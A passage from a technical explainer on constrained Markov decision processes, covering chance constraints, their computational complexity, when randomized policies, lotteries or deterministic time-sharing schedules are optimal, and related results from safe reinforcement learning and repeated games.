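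|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first map (cost) | 90% | – | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Vehicle, second map (cost) | 60% | 5,822 | – | 4,122 |
| Vehicle, second map (cost) | 10% | 4,113 | 3,330 | 1,522 |
| Fishery (catch) | 75% | no solution | 121.69 | 130.13 |

The union bound matters least when nearly every run must be safe, because its slack shrinks as the failure probability approaches zero.

Part of the improvement comes from behaviour an operator may not want. On the first map, the older policy leaves the restricted area as quickly as possible after entering it. The new policy drives on through the area, because the run has already failed and only the remaining cost matters. In the fishery, the new policy catches whatever is left once the stock has fallen below the limit. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" and say the problem suits applications where a constraint becomes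 redundant once the agent has violated it. This is true of a robot that has irretrievably lost its parcel, but a vehicle among pedestrians adds danger with every further second it stays there, so its operator should also limit the expected time it spends in the area.

None of this carries over easily to a system that never stops, because under mild assumptions about the random disturbances, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Engineers therefore often use limits on single steps for such systems, even though these limits are weak.

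### How hard it is to stay within a budget

Adding the cost so far to the state gives an exact method, but its running time grows with the size of the budget rather than the number of digits in it. Haase and Kiefer asked whether a much faster method exists. In their problem, costs are nonnegative whole numbers, every run ends, and the task is to decide whether some policy keeps the total cost within given limits with at least a given probability.

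| Setting | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no state can recur | PP-complete |
| Fixed policy, states can recur | in PSPACE, and at least as hard as PP |
| Policy to be chosen, no state can recur | PSPACE-complete |
| Policy to be chosen, states can recur | EXP-complete |

PP contains problems of deciding whether a random computation succeeds at least half the time, and it includes all of NP. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory. EXP contains those solvable in exponential time, and an EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

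The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because the policy is fixed and there is nothing to optimize. Its expected cost is easy to compute, but finding its probability of staying within a budget can require counting combinations of costs. Suppose a run passes through 50 stages, and stage $i$ independently costs $k_i$ with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The probability of staying within the budget is the number of subsets of $k_1,\dots,k_{50}$ whose sum is at most the budget, divided by $2^{50}$.

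The EXP-completeness proof uses limits that can combine several inequalities, such as a total of exactly $T$. Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is equally hard with a single upper limit, though it is already PSPACE-complete when no state can recur.

Small violations make the problem much easier. McMahan noted in 2025 that chance constraints had lacked any polynomial-time algorithm, even an approximate one, for over a decade, and that the problem remains NP-hard when policies may randomize. The rounding algorithm described earlier for deterministic policies also works here, for a fixed number of steps and a constant number of constraints. It finds a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best and which satisfies

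$$\Pr(C>d+\epsilon)\le\delta+\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, a limit of 5 units on 95% of trips becomes a limit of 5.01 units on 94% of trips.

### Learning under a probability limit

A learning algorithm has to estimate the probability of failure from experience. According to *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main obstacle is that there is no ready formula for how that probability changes with the policy's parameters. Some earlier methods replaced the constraint with a conservative bound. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between performance and safety than limiting a cumulative cost.

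*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, November 2026) extends a learning method to constraints on whole runs. The method scores each run as 1 if the agent stayed safe throughout and 0 otherwise, and estimates how changing the probability of each action would change the average score. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves performance fastest while keeping the policy near or within the safety limit.

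If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small amount. That amount depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the number of simulated runs per update grows. Estimating the probability of failure to within one percentage point, with a margin for error of 0.1% per update, requires about 166,000 runs per update. A similar condition for the direction of the update requires more runs as the number of policy parameters grows, so the guarantee requires a lot of simulation for a neural network.

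Mestres and colleagues used the method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform whole-body movements and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between waypoints without collisions. Both policies were trained in simulation and worked on the real machines without further training. The implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the theory, so the hardware results are evidence that the method works in practice but do not test the guarantee.

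For chance constraints on accumulated cost, Lu and Yi show that the number of samples need not be the main difficulty. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, the number of samples their algorithm needs is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

$$|S||A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right).$$

The term with $\epsilon$, the permitted loss of value, is the same as for an ordinary discounted MDP. The other term accounts for confirming that a policy meets the limit when its margin is $\rho$, and halving the margin quadruples this term. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. But the result assumes that a planner can solve the resulting optimization problem, which Haase and Kiefer's results suggest is hard.

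### Whether randomization is still needed

The cart and delivery robot examples show that randomization can be necessary under expected-cost and reach-avoid constraints. It can also be necessary under chance constraints, even if the agent knows the cost so far. Suppose the hilly shortcut saves 10 minutes and the robot must stay within its 5 units of charge on at least 60% of trips.

| Road after using 1 unit | Road after using 3 units | Within budget | Average time saved |
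|---|---|---|---|
| level | level | 50% | 0 minutes |
| level | shortcut | 75% | 5 minutes |
| shortcut | level | 25% | 5 minutes |
| shortcut | shortcut | 50% | 10 minutes |
| shortcut with probability 0.6 | shortcut | 60% | 8 minutes |

Only one of the four deterministic policies meets the limit, and it saves 5 minutes. A policy that randomizes after a low-cost first part of the trip saves 8 minutes.

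Randomization is not always necessary. If the robot's only aim is to stay within its budget as often as possible, a deterministic policy is enough, provided it can depend on the cost so far. The same is true if no run may exceed the budget, because the engineer can remove every action that risks an overrun and solve an ordinary MDP with the remaining actions. Schmid and colleagues add a case that can arise with continuous states. If the best trade-off between cost and safety is a curve with no straight segments, each point on it is the only optimum for some penalty for failure, so a deterministic policy can reach it.

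In some reach-avoid problems, choosing at random in each state isn't enough either. Wagner and colleagues describe an agent that can wait in its starting state indefinitely. If it leaves, it enters the goal or a forbidden state with equal probability. To reach the goal as often as possible while entering the forbidden state on at most 10% of runs, it must leave on 20% of runs. A stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability at each step will eventually leave on every run, so the agent has to choose at the start of each run whether it will leave, with a 20% chance of leaving.

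## Is the coin tossed once before the run or at every decision?

An agent can use an initial lottery, in which it draws one policy at random before the run and follows it to the end, or per-state randomization, in which it draws a new random action at each visit to a state. The choice makes no difference to the delivery robot, because each trip contains a single decision. It matters for the agent that can wait indefinitely before gambling on reaching its goal, because a lottery solves the problem but no stationary policy does.

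### Kuhn's theorem

According to Kuhn's theorem from game theory, every lottery over deterministic policies produces the same probability distribution over runs as some policy that randomizes at every decision, and vice versa. The theorem requires perfect recall, meaning that the agent never forgets what it has observed or done. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) explains both directions and examines what happens when the agent's memory is finite.

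To replace a lottery with step-by-step randomization, the agent considers which of the policies in the lottery agree with the history $h$ so far. It then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|h)=\frac{\text{total weight of the policies that agree with }h\text{ and choose }a\text{ next}}{\text{total weight of the policies that agree with }h}.$$

In the two-leg trip with toll roads, the robot can toss a fair coin at the depot to choose between "toll road on both legs" and "free road on both legs". It can instead toss the coin on the road. Both policies are still possible on the first leg, so it takes the toll road with probability 1/2. If it does, only the first policy is consistent with that choice, so it takes the toll road again. Every run has the same probability as before, but the robot has to remember which road it took first, or it would toss again for the second leg.

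In the other direction, the agent tosses all its coins in advance, one for every situation that could arise, and writes down the results. The resulting list is a deterministic policy, so the agent has drawn one policy from a lottery over deterministic policies. For example, a robot that tosses a new fair coin for each of two legs follows one of four plans, each with probability 1/4. If the run never ends, the lottery needs infinitely many policies. Main and Randour point out that infinitely many of these also need unlimited memory, because their actions follow no repeating pattern.

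With finite memory, therefore, the theorem holds in only one direction. A finite lottery over finite-memory policies still has a step-by-step equivalent, but the equivalent may need far more memory. In Main and Randour's example, a process keeps sending the agent at random to one of $n$ test states, until it sends the agent to a final state. Policy $k$ takes a special action in test state $k$, an ordinary action in the other test states, and action number $k$ in the final state. An agent that takes the ordinary action in test state 3 rules out policy 3. If it hasn't drawn a policy in advance, it has to remember which ones it has ruled out, which takes at least $2^n-1$ memory states. An agent that draws its policy at the start needs only $n$. With 20 policies, that is at least 1,048,575 states compared with 20. A controller that can also update its memory at random needs $n+1$ states, because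 it can make the draw during the first step and store the result.

### Matching only the averages

Expected-cost constraints depend only on averages, so for them the two forms don't have to produce the same runs. Suppose a lottery draws policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and let $x_i$ be the occupancy measure of that policy. The lottery's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the $x_i$. A stationary policy has the same occupancy measure if, in each state, it takes every action in proportion to that action's share:

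$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i(s,a)}{\sum_i w_i\,x_i(s)}$$

The result can be very different from the lottery weights, because a policy that spends more time in a state counts for more there.

For example, an agent at work can continue or quit at every step, and quitting is final. The discount factor is 0.9. A fair lottery between "always continue" and "quit at once" gives these shares of time:

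| Policy | Share of "continue" | Share of "quit" | Total share of being at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quit at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fair lottery between them | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The matching stationary policy quits with probability $0.05/0.55=1/11$ at each step, and not with probability 1/2.

This follows from treating the discount factor as a 10% chance that the run ends after each step. At each step, the agent quits with probability 1/11. The probability that it continues and the run then ends is also $\tfrac{10}{11}\times\tfrac1{10}=\tfrac1{11}$. The two outcomes are equally likely to come first, so the agent quits on half of all runs, as it does under the lottery. An agent that quits with probability 1/2 at each step would quit on 10 runs out of 11.

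Denardo and colleagues give a formula for converting a stationary policy back into a lottery, one state at a time. An action's weight is its share under the randomized policy divided by the share the state would have if the agent always took that action there. The weights are $0.05/0.1=1/2$ for quitting and $0.5/1=1/2$ for continuing, which recovers the fair lottery.

### When the run never ends

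For a general discount factor, the quitting probability that matches the fair lottery is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

This is 1/101 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1/1,001 at 0.999, and it approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without discounting, the conversion fails because no stationary policy quits on half of the runs. The agent never quits if its quitting probability is zero, and it eventually quits on every run if that probability is positive.

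The waiting agent in Wagner and colleagues' example has the same difficulty. It should leave on 20% of runs, so that half of those, or 10% of all runs, enter the forbidden state.

| Rule | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that enter the forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave | 0% | 0% |
| Leave with a fixed positive probability at each step | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery: always wait (0.8) or leave at once (0.2) | 10% | 10% |

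The first rule leaves allowance unused, and the second exceeds the limit. An engineer could set the probability of leaving to about 0.022% per step, so that the agent leaves on only 20% of runs within 1,000 steps. But if the agent keeps running for 10,000 steps, it leaves on 89% of runs and enters the forbidden state on about 45%.

Kuhn's theorem still applies, so the agent doesn't have to make its draw before the run. It can leave with probability 0.2 at the first step and, if it stays, wait forever. This policy randomizes during the run, but it isn't stationary, because the agent has to remember that the first step is over and stationary policies have no memory.

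Requiring minimum probabilities of reaching goals doesn't cause this problem, because waiting forever never helps an agent reach a goal. Waiting forever does help it avoid a forbidden state, so the best policy in a reach-avoid problem may have to wait forever on some runs.

### Which kinds of policy are enough

Wagner and colleagues summarize in a table which classes of policy always contain an optimal one if some policy meets the constraint. All the policies in the table are stationary, including those that the lotteries choose from.

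| Problem | Deterministic policy | Randomized policy | Lottery over deterministic policies | Lottery over randomized policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit on a discounted total | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reach one goal, with a minimum probability of reaching another | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit on a long-run average | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reach a goal, with a limit on entering forbidden states | no | no | yes | yes |
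| Keep returning to one region, with a minimum probability of also returning to another | no | no | only with one extra bit of memory | yes |

Ross's result that a stationary policy is enough assumes a single recurring set of states. The waiting agent can settle in its starting state, the goal or the forbidden state, so the row on long-run averages doesn't contradict that result.

The last row concerns recurrence, meaning that the agent visits a region infinitely often. In an example adapted from Wagner and colleagues, a robot at a junction can drive to a charger or a work site, and it returns to the junction after each visit. The goal is to maximize the probability that the robot keeps returning to the work site, subject to at least a 90% probability that it keeps returning to the charger.

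A deterministic stationary policy always turns the same way at the junction, so the robot visits only one of the two places. A lottery over these policies has to pick the charger on at least 90% of runs, which leaves at most 10% for the work site. Alternating deterministically between the two places achieves both goals on every run and needs only one bit of memory, to record which place the robot visited last. Tossing a coin at every visit to the junction also works, because the robot then keeps returning to both places with probability 1. So per-state randomization succeeds here and a lottery over deterministic stationary policies fails, the opposite of what happens with the waiting agent.

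Some problems combine both difficulties. For these, Wagner and colleagues prove that a lottery over two randomized stationary policies is always enough. They first group the states among which the agent can circulate forever. The lottery determines how often the agent ends up in each group. Once in a group, the agent chooses at random among the actions that keep it there, so it keeps returning to every state in the group.

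### How many policies the lottery needs

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, study lotteries for a much wider range of goals, where payoffs can be almost any function of the whole run. The probability of any event counts as an expected payoff, so the results cover chance constraints as well as discounted totals and long-run averages. If each of $d$ payoffs has a finite expectation under every policy, a lottery over at most $d+1$ deterministic policies can achieve any combination of expected payoffs that any policy achieves. If some expectations are infinite but well defined, lotteries over finitely many deterministic policies can come as close as one likes but may not match exactly.

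The deterministic policies in these lotteries may need memory. In one of Main and Randour's examples, a commuter can cycle to work or try to take a train, which a strike often delays. The commuter wants a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 units of time and an average journey of less than 27. No deterministic plan achieves both, but a lottery between "keep trying the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. The second plan needs memory because the commuter has to count the attempts.

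In another example, the agent earns one kind of reward at each step until it decides to switch, and a second kind at each step afterwards. The first kind has a discount factor of 1/2 and the second 3/4. Each switching time gives a different corner of the set of achievable combinations, so the set has infinitely many corners and isn't a polytope. Mixing three deterministic policies is still enough to achieve any one combination, but those policies may have to count arbitrarily many steps.

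*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) applies initial lotteries to vehicles with continuous positions and controls. The bound for finite problems still holds, so a lottery needs at most $K+1$ plans for $K$ constraints, and two are enough when the only constraint is a limit on the probability of failure. (The objective is also a payoff, so the general bound would be $K+2$. One fewer plan is enough because an optimal combination lies on the boundary of the achievable set, but the printed proof omits this step.) *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (Luo and Pappas, 2024) finds that two deterministic policies are also enough for a transmitter with a cap on how often it can send updates.

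Ono and colleagues also prove that the lottery's advantage over the best deterministic plan equals the duality gap, which was 3 minutes for the delivery robot. Searching for the right multiplier also produces the two plans, and the failure limit then determines their probabilities. The size of the advantage differed between two of their simulations.

| Problem | Failure limit | Cautious plan | Riskier plan | Probability of the riskier plan | Average distance with the lottery |
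|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path around obstacles | 2% | distance 130.8, risk 0.64% | distance 98.7, risk 2.28% | 83.0% | 104.2 |
| Mars landing, then a drive to two science targets | 0.1% | distance 645.49, risk 0.016% | distance 641.02, risk 0.574% | 15.1% | 644.8 |

In both cases the cautious plan is the best deterministic one. The lottery shortens the average path around the obstacles by 20%, but the drive on Mars by only 0.1%. On 200 maps with randomly placed obstacles, the lottery beat the best deterministic plan on 37, often by very little, and matched it on the rest. It adds almost no computing time. Finding the lottery for the first problem took 20.52 seconds, compared with 20.38 for the deterministic plan.

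### The same average with a different spread

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same averages, but their individual runs can differ widely. Suppose the agent at work earns 1 for each step it continues, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Fair lottery before the run | Quitting with probability 1/11 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3.1 |
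| Probability of earning nothing | 50% | 9% |
| Probability of earning more than 9 | 50% | 12% |

If the delivery robot makes 100 trips a day, it can also toss its coin each morning and take the same route all day, or toss it before every trip. Both rules average 7 minutes per trip and 2 failures per day. But the probability of five or more failures in a day is 19% with the morning toss and 5% with a toss before every trip. If the company's staff can trace only four missing parcels a day, tossing before every trip is clearly better.

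A lottery doesn't always increase the spread. On the toll roads, drawing once to choose which of the two legs to pay for keeps the total constant, while tossing separately for each leg makes it vary. The spread depends on how the policies in the lottery combine their actions over a run.

The conversion formula is therefore only certain to preserve the probability of exceeding a budget if the state includes the cost so far.

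### After the coin has landed

Once the coin toss results in the fast route, the delivery robot's risk of failure is 4%, twice the limit, and anyone who sees the result knows this.

How much a single toss changes the expected number of failures depends on how many trips it decides. Before any toss, the expected number over a day of 100 trips is 2. If the robot tosses once in the morning and gets "fast", the number rises to 4. If it tosses before every trip and gets "fast" on the first, the number rises only to 2.02. The first customer's risk is 4% in either case, and whether that customer has grounds for complaint is a separate, moral question.

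Ono and colleagues discuss this problem for the Mars landing. With 1,000 landers, of which 999 should land safely, the lottery means sending 849 to one site and 151 to the other. With a single lander, the risk depends on what the observer knows. It is 0.1%, as required, for someone who doesn't know the result of the toss, but 0.574%, almost six times the limit, for someone who knows that the toss chose the riskier site.

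The same thing can happen without a coin. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that can't observe their state directly and have to work with probabilities. In their example, a rover can drive through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would cause damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's expected cost must not exceed 5, and its sensor is right 80% of the time.

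If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. An optimal policy can still send the rover in, because the expected cost after the opposite report is only 2 and the two average 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Banning randomization wouldn't prevent it, because the policy is already deterministic. The sensor reading has the same effect as a coin toss, since lucky readings offset unlucky ones.

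Replanning during the run doesn't solve the problem either. In a simplified version of the example, the rover earns 12 on average if it sticks to its original plan, and 10 if it starts with a different action. If it starts on the original plan and then replans after a report of rocks, it switches to tunnel B and earns less than 10 on average.

Ho and colleagues instead require the limit to hold after every history. Let $W(h_t)$ be the expected cost up to step $t$ given the history $h_t$, and let $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ be the expected future cost, where $b_t$ is the agent's current belief about its state. A policy is admissible if

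$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^\pi(b_t)\le\hat c$$

at every step and after every history that can occur, where $\hat c$ is the original limit. They prove that if any admissible policy exists, some deterministic policy is optimal.

The proof removes the randomization one history at a time. Suppose an admissible policy chooses at random among several actions. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the limit must also hold after each of them. Averaging over what the agent might observe next shows that each action satisfies the limit by itself. The agent can therefore take whichever of these actions has the highest expected reward, which is at least as good as choosing at random and still satisfies the limit.

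This argument fails for an ordinary constrained MDP, where the limit applies only at the start and one action can use the margin left by another. Removing that possibility forces the delivery robot to take the safe route every time, as with the operator who applies the 98% limit afresh after each toss. If an agent observes all its costs and they are never negative, no single run may exceed the limit under the new condition.

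The limit can also be checked throughout a run without giving up randomization. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) design a shield, a mechanism that blocks a learning agent's unsafe choices. The shield tracks a budget, the probability of a violation that it still permits during the rest of the run. At each step, the agent can randomize both its action and the budgets it assigns to the possible next states. The expected next budget must not exceed the current one, even under the worst transition probabilities the shield is designed to handle. Under mild assumptions, the shield permits exactly the policies that meet the original limit under all these transition probabilities.

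The delivery robot starts with a budget of 2%. The fast route needs 4% and the safe route needs nothing, so a fair coin uses 2% on average, and the shield permits it. The waiting agent starts with 10%. Leaving needs a budget of 50%, so the agent leaves with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.8 it waits and sets its budget to zero. The shield then blocks it from ever leaving, so the budget provides the memory that a stationary policy lacks.

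## Can a fixed schedule replace the coin?

An agent with memory can keep count instead of tossing a coin. If a robot should take the fast route half the time, it can take it on every second trip. Such a time-sharing schedule is deterministic but not stationary, because the agent has to remember its place in the sequence. A schedule can match the randomized optimum only if the choice comes up repeatedly and the constraint applies to the sum of the results.

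### Long-run averages

Suppose a delivery robot works continuously and every trip, even a failed one, ends back at the depot. The fast route takes 4 minutes and delivers 96% of parcels, an average of 0.24 per minute. The safe route takes 10 minutes and delivers every parcel, or 0.1 per minute. The fast route follows a main road, and a traffic rule lets the robot spend at most half its time there.

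Alternating between the routes leaves most of this allowance unused, because the robot spends only 4 of every 14 minutes on the main road. Five fast trips followed by two safe ones work better. The robot then spends 20 minutes on each route and delivers an average of 6.8 parcels in 40 minutes, or 0.17 per minute, which is halfway between the two rates.

In *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, Altman and Shwartz (1993) call this method policy time sharing. The agent alternates between several deterministic stationary policies and switches when it reaches a chosen reference state, such as the depot. They show that some policy of this kind is optimal for problems with long-run average costs, including constrained ones.

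To calculate the schedule, we divide time into cycles, each of which runs from one visit to the reference state to the next. Under one stationary policy, the long-run average cost is the expected cost of a cycle divided by its expected length. Suppose policy $i$ has an expected cost of $W_i$ and an expected length of $\tau_i$ per cycle, and the schedule uses it for $n_i$ cycles in every round. The average cost per step is then

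$$\frac{\sum_i n_iW_i}{\sum_i n_i\tau_i}.$$

To give policy $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the time, the agent must choose $n_i$ in proportion to $\alpha_i/\tau_i$. For the robot, these ratios are $0.5/4$ and $0.5/10$, so it makes five fast trips for every two safe ones. If the ratios don't reduce to small whole numbers, the agent can keep a running total of the time spent on each policy and, at each return, pick the one furthest behind its share.

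The schedule needs at most $m+1$ deterministic policies for $m$ limits. This earlier bound holds under mild conditions even with continuous states and actions, according to *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011). Altman and Shwartz found that in some problems with infinitely many states, an optimal schedule is easy to compute when no optimal stationary policy is available.

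The long-run average doesn't restrict the length of a round. A robot that makes 500 fast trips and then 200 safe ones has the same average as before, but it spends more than 33 hours at a time on the main road. An operator who cares about the average over shorter periods should keep the rounds short.

### Counting actions instead of policies

An agent can also keep a separate count in each state where the optimal policy randomizes. With one limit, the policy needs to randomize in only one state. Ross proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, in this case, a round-robin policy without randomization is optimal for long-run averages. He conjectured the same for a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole history but needs hardly more storage than a stationary deterministic policy.

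*Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) explains why counting can work. For each state, Altman and Shwartz consider the fraction of visits on which the agent takes each action. Under their conditions, the limits of these fractions determine the long-run averages, so it doesn't matter whether the agent produces the fractions by chance or by counting. The agent can also change its behaviour for any finite time, for example while it learns how the process works, without affecting the averages.

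In the monitoring problem, the optimal policy described earlier tosses a fair coin in every location, which gives each location the required third of the agent's time. If the agent instead alternates between the two available actions in each location, starting from its base, $R_0$, it repeats the sequence

$$R_0,\;R_1,\;R_1,\;R_0,\;R_2,\;R_2.$$

It spends exactly a third of its time in each location, without a coin.

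### Conditions on the process

Both methods require that the agent be able to return and make the choice again. Ross ensures this by assuming a single recurring set of states. Altman and Shwartz (1991) allow countably many states but also require the agent to reach the recurring set, and return to each state within it, in finite expected time.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The monitoring problem violates them, since a policy that stays at whichever of $R_1$ and $R_2$ it reaches has two recurring sets. Switching between whole policies at the base would fail if one of them stayed at $R_1$ forever, because the agent would never return to the base. Alternating between actions works because the agent always leaves $R_1$ or $R_2$ on its second step there.

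In such problems, a schedule can even be better than a lottery. Suppose the monitoring agent draws one of three plans before it starts:

| Plan | Probability | Time at $R_0$ | Time at $R_1$ | Time at $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at $R_1$ | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at $R_2$ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat $R_0,R_1,R_0,R_2$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each location's expected share is a third, so the lottery meets both limits on average, but every run breaks at least one of them. The six-step schedule meets both on every run.

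*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a limit on the expected average cost with a stricter limit, which the average cost itself must meet with probability one. The two limits are equivalent for some classes of processes, but for many others they allow different policies and have different optima. If the agent can get from any state to any other, and some policy meets the stricter limit, nearly optimal stationary policies exist for that limit. They do not always exist when the limit applies only to the expected average.

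### Discounted totals

Discounting makes the timing of each action matter. Suppose a security camera can point at the front or back door at each step. The owner wants it to watch the front door as much as possible but spend at least half of its discounted time on the back. The best share for the front door is therefore one half. Step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so under a fixed schedule, the camera must face the front door on steps whose weights add up to 1/2.

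A greedy rule does this when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. At each step, the camera watches the front door if the step's weight still fits within the remaining share, and the back door otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weights begin 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, and the rule gives this schedule:

| Steps spent on the front door | Weight added | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.46856 | 0.46856 |
| 11 | 0.03138 | 0.49994 |
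| 71 | 0.00006 | 0.499996 |

The camera skips steps 6 to 10 because each would take the total above one half. The total approaches one half as the schedule continues.

The steps from $t$ onwards have a combined weight of $\gamma^t$. Suppose the share still needed, $R$, is at most $\gamma^t$, as it is at the start. If the camera uses step $t$, $R$ falls to at most $\gamma^t-(1-\gamma)\gamma^t=\gamma^{t+1}$. If the camera skips the step, $R$ must be below $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is at most $\gamma^{t+1}$ provided that $1-\gamma\le\gamma$. The rule therefore works because the later steps can always supply $R$, and $R$ shrinks to zero.

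When $\gamma$ is below 1/2, the first step outweighs all the later ones together. With $\gamma=0.4$, the first step has weight 0.6 and the later ones have a total of 0.4. The front door's share is at least 0.6 if the camera starts there and at most 0.4 if it doesn't, so no fixed schedule can make it one half.

When the discount factor is below 1/2, increasing it doesn't always help. Sorin's *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1986) gives an example that requires a share of 7/8. With $\gamma=1/8$, the first step alone has this weight. With $\gamma=1/4$, the first step has weight 3/4 and the second 3/16. Using both gives at least 15/16, while using the first without the second gives at most 13/16, so no schedule gives exactly 7/8.

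With $m$ options instead of two, a discount factor of at least $1-1/m$ is enough. Before step $t$, the options' remaining shares add up to $\gamma^t$, so the largest is at least $\gamma^t/m$. The weight of step $t$ is no larger than this, so the agent can always give the step to the option with the largest remaining share. The bound can't be improved in general. For example, three options can't have equal shares when $\gamma=0.6$, because the first step alone has weight 0.4, which is more than 1/3.

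### When actions change the state

The camera can choose either door at every step, whatever it did before. In most MDPs, an action changes the later choices, so the greedy argument doesn't apply directly.

A schedule can still sometimes replace the coin. With a discount factor of 1/2 and a limit of 1/4 on expected discounted crossings, the cart's best stationary policy crosses from West with probability 1/3 each minute. Suppose a cart starting at West instead waits exactly one minute and then crosses. The cart starts at West with probability 1/2 and the crossing is discounted by 1/2, so the expected discounted crossings are exactly 1/4. The expected return is 1.25, the same as with the randomized policy.

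This works because the limit happens to match one of the available crossing times. With a limit of 1/5, crossing in the second minute is too early. The best fixed schedule crosses in the third minute and gives a return of 1.125, compared with 1.2 for the best randomized policy.

When a schedule alone isn't enough, the agent can use a policy that stops randomizing after some step. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, describes this kind of policy. With $n$ limits, randomization before that step adds at most $n$ actions in total, counted over all states and times. A stationary randomized policy, by contrast, may require infinitely many coin tosses during a run.

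For the limit of 1/5, one toss is enough. A cart that starts at West waits for the first minute, then crosses in the second with probability 0.6. If it doesn't cross then, it crosses in the third. The expected discounted number of crossings is

$$\tfrac12\left(0.6\times\tfrac12+0.4\times\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac15,$$

and the return is 1.2. Feinberg and Shwartz also describe an algorithm for finding such policies, and *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves it.

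### The parallel in repeated games

Game theorists have asked the same question about players who repeat a game and value the discounted average of their payoffs. Some outcomes require the players to switch between pairs of actions, for example to take turns receiving the larger payoff. Many proofs assumed the players could coordinate by watching a public coin.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, prove that sufficiently patient players don't need the coin, because a deterministic sequence can give exactly the same average payoffs in equilibrium. The result covers payoffs that give every player strictly more than the worst outcome the others can impose, provided that the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

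Matching the total isn't enough, because a player may abandon the sequence partway through if the rest is unattractive. The camera's greedy schedule has this weakness. It spends its first six steps at the front door, which then gets only 5.9% of the remaining discounted time. An owner who reconsidered the plan at that point would want to change it.

Fudenberg and Maskin fix this by building the sequence from short cycles whose averages are already close to the target. The camera could use two cycles, front–back and back–front. With $\gamma=0.9$, repeating the first gives the front door 52.6% of the discounted time, and repeating the second gives it 47.4%. Choosing greedily between the two cycles gives it exactly half in total. From any step onwards, its share of the remaining discounted time stays between 42.6% and 57.4%. With a high enough discount factor, the agent can keep this share as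 close to the target as required.

The discount factor that players need depends on the payoffs they want. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives a game in which the equilibrium payoffs without a public coin don't form a convex set, however patient the players are. So at each discount factor, some mixtures of achievable payoffs are out of reach, though these mixtures may differ from one discount factor to another.

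### Schedules driven by feedback

A schedule worked out in advance requires a model of the process. An agent without a model can instead measure how far it has missed each limit so far and correct its behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this by continuing to update the multipliers after training, so that the agent switches between policies at the right times.

During training, the agent treats the multipliers as part of its state and learns a good response to every combination of them. During deployment, it works in periods of $T_0$ steps. After each period, it updates the multiplier for limit $i$:

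$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda_i-\frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_t\left[r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\right]\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the required average, $\eta$ is the step size, and the sum covers the period that just ended. As long as the multiplier never reaches zero after the start, it is proportional to the agent's accumulated deficit.

Suppose the camera now has to watch the back door for at least half of its undiscounted time. We set $\eta=0.5$, start the multiplier $\lambda$ at 0 and update it after every step. A step at the front door earns 1 and a step at the back door earns $\lambda$, so the camera watches the front door while $\lambda$ is below 1. Each step there raises $\lambda$ by 0.25, so $\lambda$ reaches 1 after four steps. If the camera breaks the tie in favour of the back door, it alternates between the doors from then on. It has spent 48% of its time on the back door after 100 steps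 and 49.8% after 1,000.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one. The long-run expected reward is within

$$\frac{\eta B^2}{2}$$

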